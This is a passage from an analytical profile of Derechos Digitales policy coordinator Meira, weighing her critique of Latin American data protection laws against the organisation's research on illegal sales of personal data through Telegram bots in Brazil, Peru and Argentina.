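Meira was writing for Derechos Digitales by June 2025, though it is unclear when she joined. She coordinates public policy there, and *Latin America in a Glimpse* (2025), by Lara, Lara-Castro and Balla, lists Paloma Lara-Castro as the public policy director. The organisation's policy positions are therefore not necessarily Meira's.

Meira's earliest bylined piece from this period is a column about Argentina, written with L. Mantilla-León. In 2025 the Argentine government put its cybersecurity agency, national cybersecurity strategy and computer emergency team under SIDE, the state intelligence secretariat. In the English version, which Derechos Digitales (2025) published on 6 June, Meira and Mantilla-León object that no institution effectively supervises the country's intelligence agencies. They also link the change to the government's alignment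 with the United States and Israel.

Putting cybersecurity under an intelligence service is not unusual. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The column's objection therefore depends on how weak Argentina's oversight is. If SIDE both spies on people and protects the databases that hold their records, someone outside SIDE has to be able to check what it does with those records.

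### The JOTA article

Meira wrote her article for JOTA by herself. It was published on 28 January 2026, International Data Protection Day, which marks the 1981 signing of the Council of Europe's Convention 108, the first binding treaty on data protection. The title translates as "more reasons to fight than to celebrate". The article does not mention children or AI.

She starts by distinguishing privacy from data protection, which people often treat as the same thing. Privacy is a broad right to intimacy and personal autonomy. Data protection is the set of rules on how others may collect, use and secure information that can identify a person. Most Latin American constitutions and legal systems recognise a right to privacy, and over the past decade countries in the region have been passing data protection laws.

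Meira accepts that the region's new data protection laws are progress. Paraguay approved one at the end of 2025, and Chile's was due to take effect in 2026. Brazil's LGPD had become a model for the region, and she described talks on EU recognition of it as advanced. But Honduras, Bolivia and Guatemala still had no specific data protection law. Meira also says a law can do harm, and gives the example of El Salvador, where critics say the legislation damages freedom of expression and of the press.

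She mainly asks whether rules that countries have largely imported from Europe change anything in practice. She cites the illegal sale of personal data on the messaging app Telegram as a symptom of the gap between the rules and practice. In her view, the laws do not yet effectively limit an economy that turns personal information into a product.

She then gives three reasons:

- Data protection law assumes that the organisation holding the data is more powerful than the person it describes. In Brazil that imbalance is deeper, because digital literacy is lower than in rich countries and fewer people can use the rights the law gives them.
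- Regulators are weak. The ANPD was short of money and staff, some countries had never set up a regulator, and Mexico dissolved its own, INAI, in early 2025.
- Public bodies and companies keep leaking data, which she reads as a sign that they have not made data protection central to how they work.

She wants Latin American countries to engage critically with the European model and develop their own answers, but she does not conclude that they should drop it.

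### Personal data for sale on Telegram

When Meira wrote, her employer had not yet released the research she was relying on. Derechos Digitales' *Identities for sale* (2026) came out on 11 March. The English edition names no authors, and it was Lara-Castro whom the newspaper El País interviewed about it, according to Derechos Digitales' *Illegal trade in personal data on Telegram* (2026). Meira's part in the research, if she had one, is unknown. (A footnote does cite her column on Argentina.)

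The researchers did their fieldwork between October 2024 and February 2025. They looked for public Telegram groups, where members can write to each other, and channels, where only the administrators post. They searched by hand and with scripts for words such as "sale" and "data", and followed up complaints on social media. Tracing the links that sellers posted to other groups worked best. They ended up with 27 groups and channels in three countries, and read the messages without contacting any seller or buyer.

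| | Brazil | Peru | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 groups | 8 groups, 2 channels | 1 group, 6 channels |
| How a sale works | A bot answers basic queries free and charges for details. | In some groups a bot shows names free and hides the rest until the user pays. | A seller agrees a price in a private chat, then switches on the bot. |
| Prices in US dollars | From 1 for a week to 78.80 for two years | From 2.20 for three days to 116.20 for a year | From 3.50 for a day to 15 for permanent access |
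| Usual payment | Pix, the central bank's instant transfer system | Yape and Plin, two phone wallets | Mercado Pago; some sellers take cryptocurrency |

The ten Brazilian groups had about 247,000 members between them, though the same person can join several. A buyer types a command followed by someone's CPF, the Brazilian taxpayer number, and the bot sends back a text file. According to Derechos Digitales' *Identities for Sale* (2026), the file can contain the person's estimated income, credit scores, past jobs and salaries, welfare payments, phone lines, old and current addresses, and vaccination record. It also names relatives and neighbours. A buyer without the number can search by name.

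In Peru, the bots also supplied fingerprints, signatures and images of identity cards good enough to use in forgeries. Some of those cards belonged to children. Other commands, in Peru and Argentina, listed whole families, including the children's names and dates of birth. One Argentine record showed a teenage girl's photograph, name, identity number and date of birth under the watermark of a restricted police communications system.

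The researchers found people who said that others had used such data against them. A Brazilian woman wrote on social media that a man had bought her details and her mother's from a Telegram group and was threatening her to get intimate videos. These individual testimonies don't show how often this happens. The researchers also emphasize the cartoon schoolgirls that some groups used as advertising, and place these drawings alongside national statistics on sexual violence, but the drawings show little about who buys the data or why. The family searches are much better evidence of a danger to children.

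### Where the data comes from

Derechos Digitales suspects that much of the material comes from government databases, but says it cannot prove this. The field names and file formats look like the output of a structured database, and normally only the state holds some of the records, such as vaccination histories.

The files from Peru give the most specific clues about whether the bots had live access to official systems. Some recorded the user who had made the query, the institution it came from and a transaction number, as if someone were using an official's login. Some police and court certificates had the same date and time as the request to the bot. The researchers leave open whether the bots had live access or imitated it very well. They do not report checking any of the records against the people they described. In Argentina, where the sellers offered nothing for free, the researchers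 relied on samples that the sellers had posted to show that the service worked.

Companies also seem to be a source. The Brazilian files include credit scores and consumer categories that match the products of Serasa, a private credit bureau. El Imparcial's *Casi 13 millones de datos personales de mexicanos aparecen a la venta* (2026) reports a later case in Mexico, where the government was investigating an offer of almost 13 million personal records on Telegram and whether they came from databases linked to 13 companies. Call centres were among the suspected sources. Mexico had already dissolved INAI by then, but there is no evidence that INAI would have prevented the leak.

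### How far this supports Meira

The trade continued openly even though all three countries had data protection laws, Argentina since 2000. This is good evidence for Meira's claim that passing a law is not enough, but poor evidence that the laws fail because they are European in origin. The study includes no European country for comparison. It also has no figures from before the laws took effect, so the trade might have been larger without them.

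The payment methods point to a simpler explanation. Pix transfers are traceable, and the Peruvian wallets and Mercado Pago show the recipient's name. Breaking into computers has been a crime in Brazil since 2012, with heavier penalties for selling what was taken. Investigators in Brazil therefore had a law to apply and payments to trace, yet the groups still ran around the clock.

Her point about digital literacy applies poorly to this market. Literacy matters when an app asks for consent or when someone wants to correct a credit record. But a person who understands the LGPD perfectly still can't stop a clinic from leaking a vaccination record, or exercise any rights against an anonymous seller. Better security at the organizations that hold the data would help, as would a regulator able to require it.

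That makes the ANPD the most important part of her argument. Brazil created it within the presidency in 2019 and moved it under the justice ministry in 2022. Provisional Measure 1.317, of September 2025, ended its subordination to the ministry, gave it technical, administrative and decision-making autonomy, and created specialist posts. Formally, it is now much more independent than its counterparts in Peru, where the regulator is part of the justice ministry, and Argentina, where it reports to the chief of cabinet.

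The fieldwork ended months before the ANPD's status changed, so the study cannot show whether the new status helps. It also offers little evidence of the shortages. Meira gives no figures and relies on a 2023 news report in which the ANPD asked for a structure to match its task. She is probably right about the shortages, though, because the agency has also had to enforce the ECA Digital since March 2026, and legal autonomy does not itself provide money for inspectors.

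Autonomy also matters less if the agency can do little to the public bodies it supervises. The LGPD has a chapter on them, but Derechos Digitales finds its rules hardly stricter than those for everyone else. When a public body breaks the law, the ANPD may recommend measures to stop the violation. The organisation wants a tougher regime for the state:

- Officials would see only the data their job requires, and would lose their login as soon as they changed posts.
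- The law would forbid mass queries without a justification for each case, and systems would raise an alert when someone made them.
- Outside auditors would regularly examine the main public databases and publish what they found.
- Agencies would have to report breaches quickly and explain the cause.

It also proposes that the region's countries form joint investigation teams, a more operational version of the regulators' forum in the 2022 report. For children, it recommends impact assessments of public and private systems that process their data, and limits on what data school technology may collect. Meira had asked for much the same in schools when she spoke at the UN in 2023.

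### The case for European-style laws

Defenders of the European model can answer Meira's point about inequality by noting that a law of this kind puts most of the work on the organisation that holds the data. The organisation must have a legal ground for using the data and keep it secure, whether or not the person concerned has ever heard of the LGPD. A regulator can investigate without waiting for a complaint. This suits an unequal country better than a system that leaves people to protect themselves by reading contracts.

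Sharing a model also lets a poorer regulator borrow from a richer one. In 2022, for example, Meira and her co-signatories used the European fine against Instagram to argue for stricter treatment of children's data in Brazil. That decision would have been much harder to use if Brazil had written a law with its own concepts. Companies benefit too, because they can move personal data out of the EU more easily to a country whose protection the EU recognises as adequate.

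Recognition is a weaker guide to what happens in practice. The EU has treated Argentina's law as adequate since 2003, but in 2021 someone posted more than 116,000 photographs from the national identity registry on Telegram. By September 2025, the authorities had published no conclusive findings about who was responsible.

So the defence answers her doubts about the design of these laws fairly well but hardly addresses her doubts about enforcement. The European model requires an independent regulator with adequate resources, so the ANPD's staff shortage is a departure from that model, not a result of copying it. Meira names no provision of the LGPD that suits Brazil badly. Her stricter rules for public databases would be a real addition, but they would make just as much sense in a European country such as Portugal. Her article makes a convincing case for giving the ANPD more money and staff,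 but it doesn't explain what a Latin American data protection law would do differently.

### The AI governance session in Fortaleza

Her former colleagues at Data Privacy Brasil had raised the same worry about imported rules when writing about AI law in 2023. By late 2026, Derechos Digitales was working on an earlier stage of the problem, the international talks where governments decide what such rules should contain.

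On 29 October 2026 Derechos Digitales announced a three-hour session on the global governance of AI, which it was organising with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). The session was scheduled for 4 November in Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil, the day before the main programme of the Latin American and Caribbean Internet Governance Forum. Derechos Digitales represents civil society on the forum's multistakeholder committee.

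The announcement names two participants from the organisation, Meira and co-executive director Jamila Venturini. People from different sectors, attending in person and online, were to discuss how the region could influence the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the AI Impact Summits. The organisers wanted them to produce regional priorities and proposals for giving Latin America and the Caribbean a larger role in both.

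This is the clearest link between Meira and AI policy since her 2023 UN statement. The organisers published the announcement six days beforehand, and it does not set out the position she planned to argue or show that she spoke.
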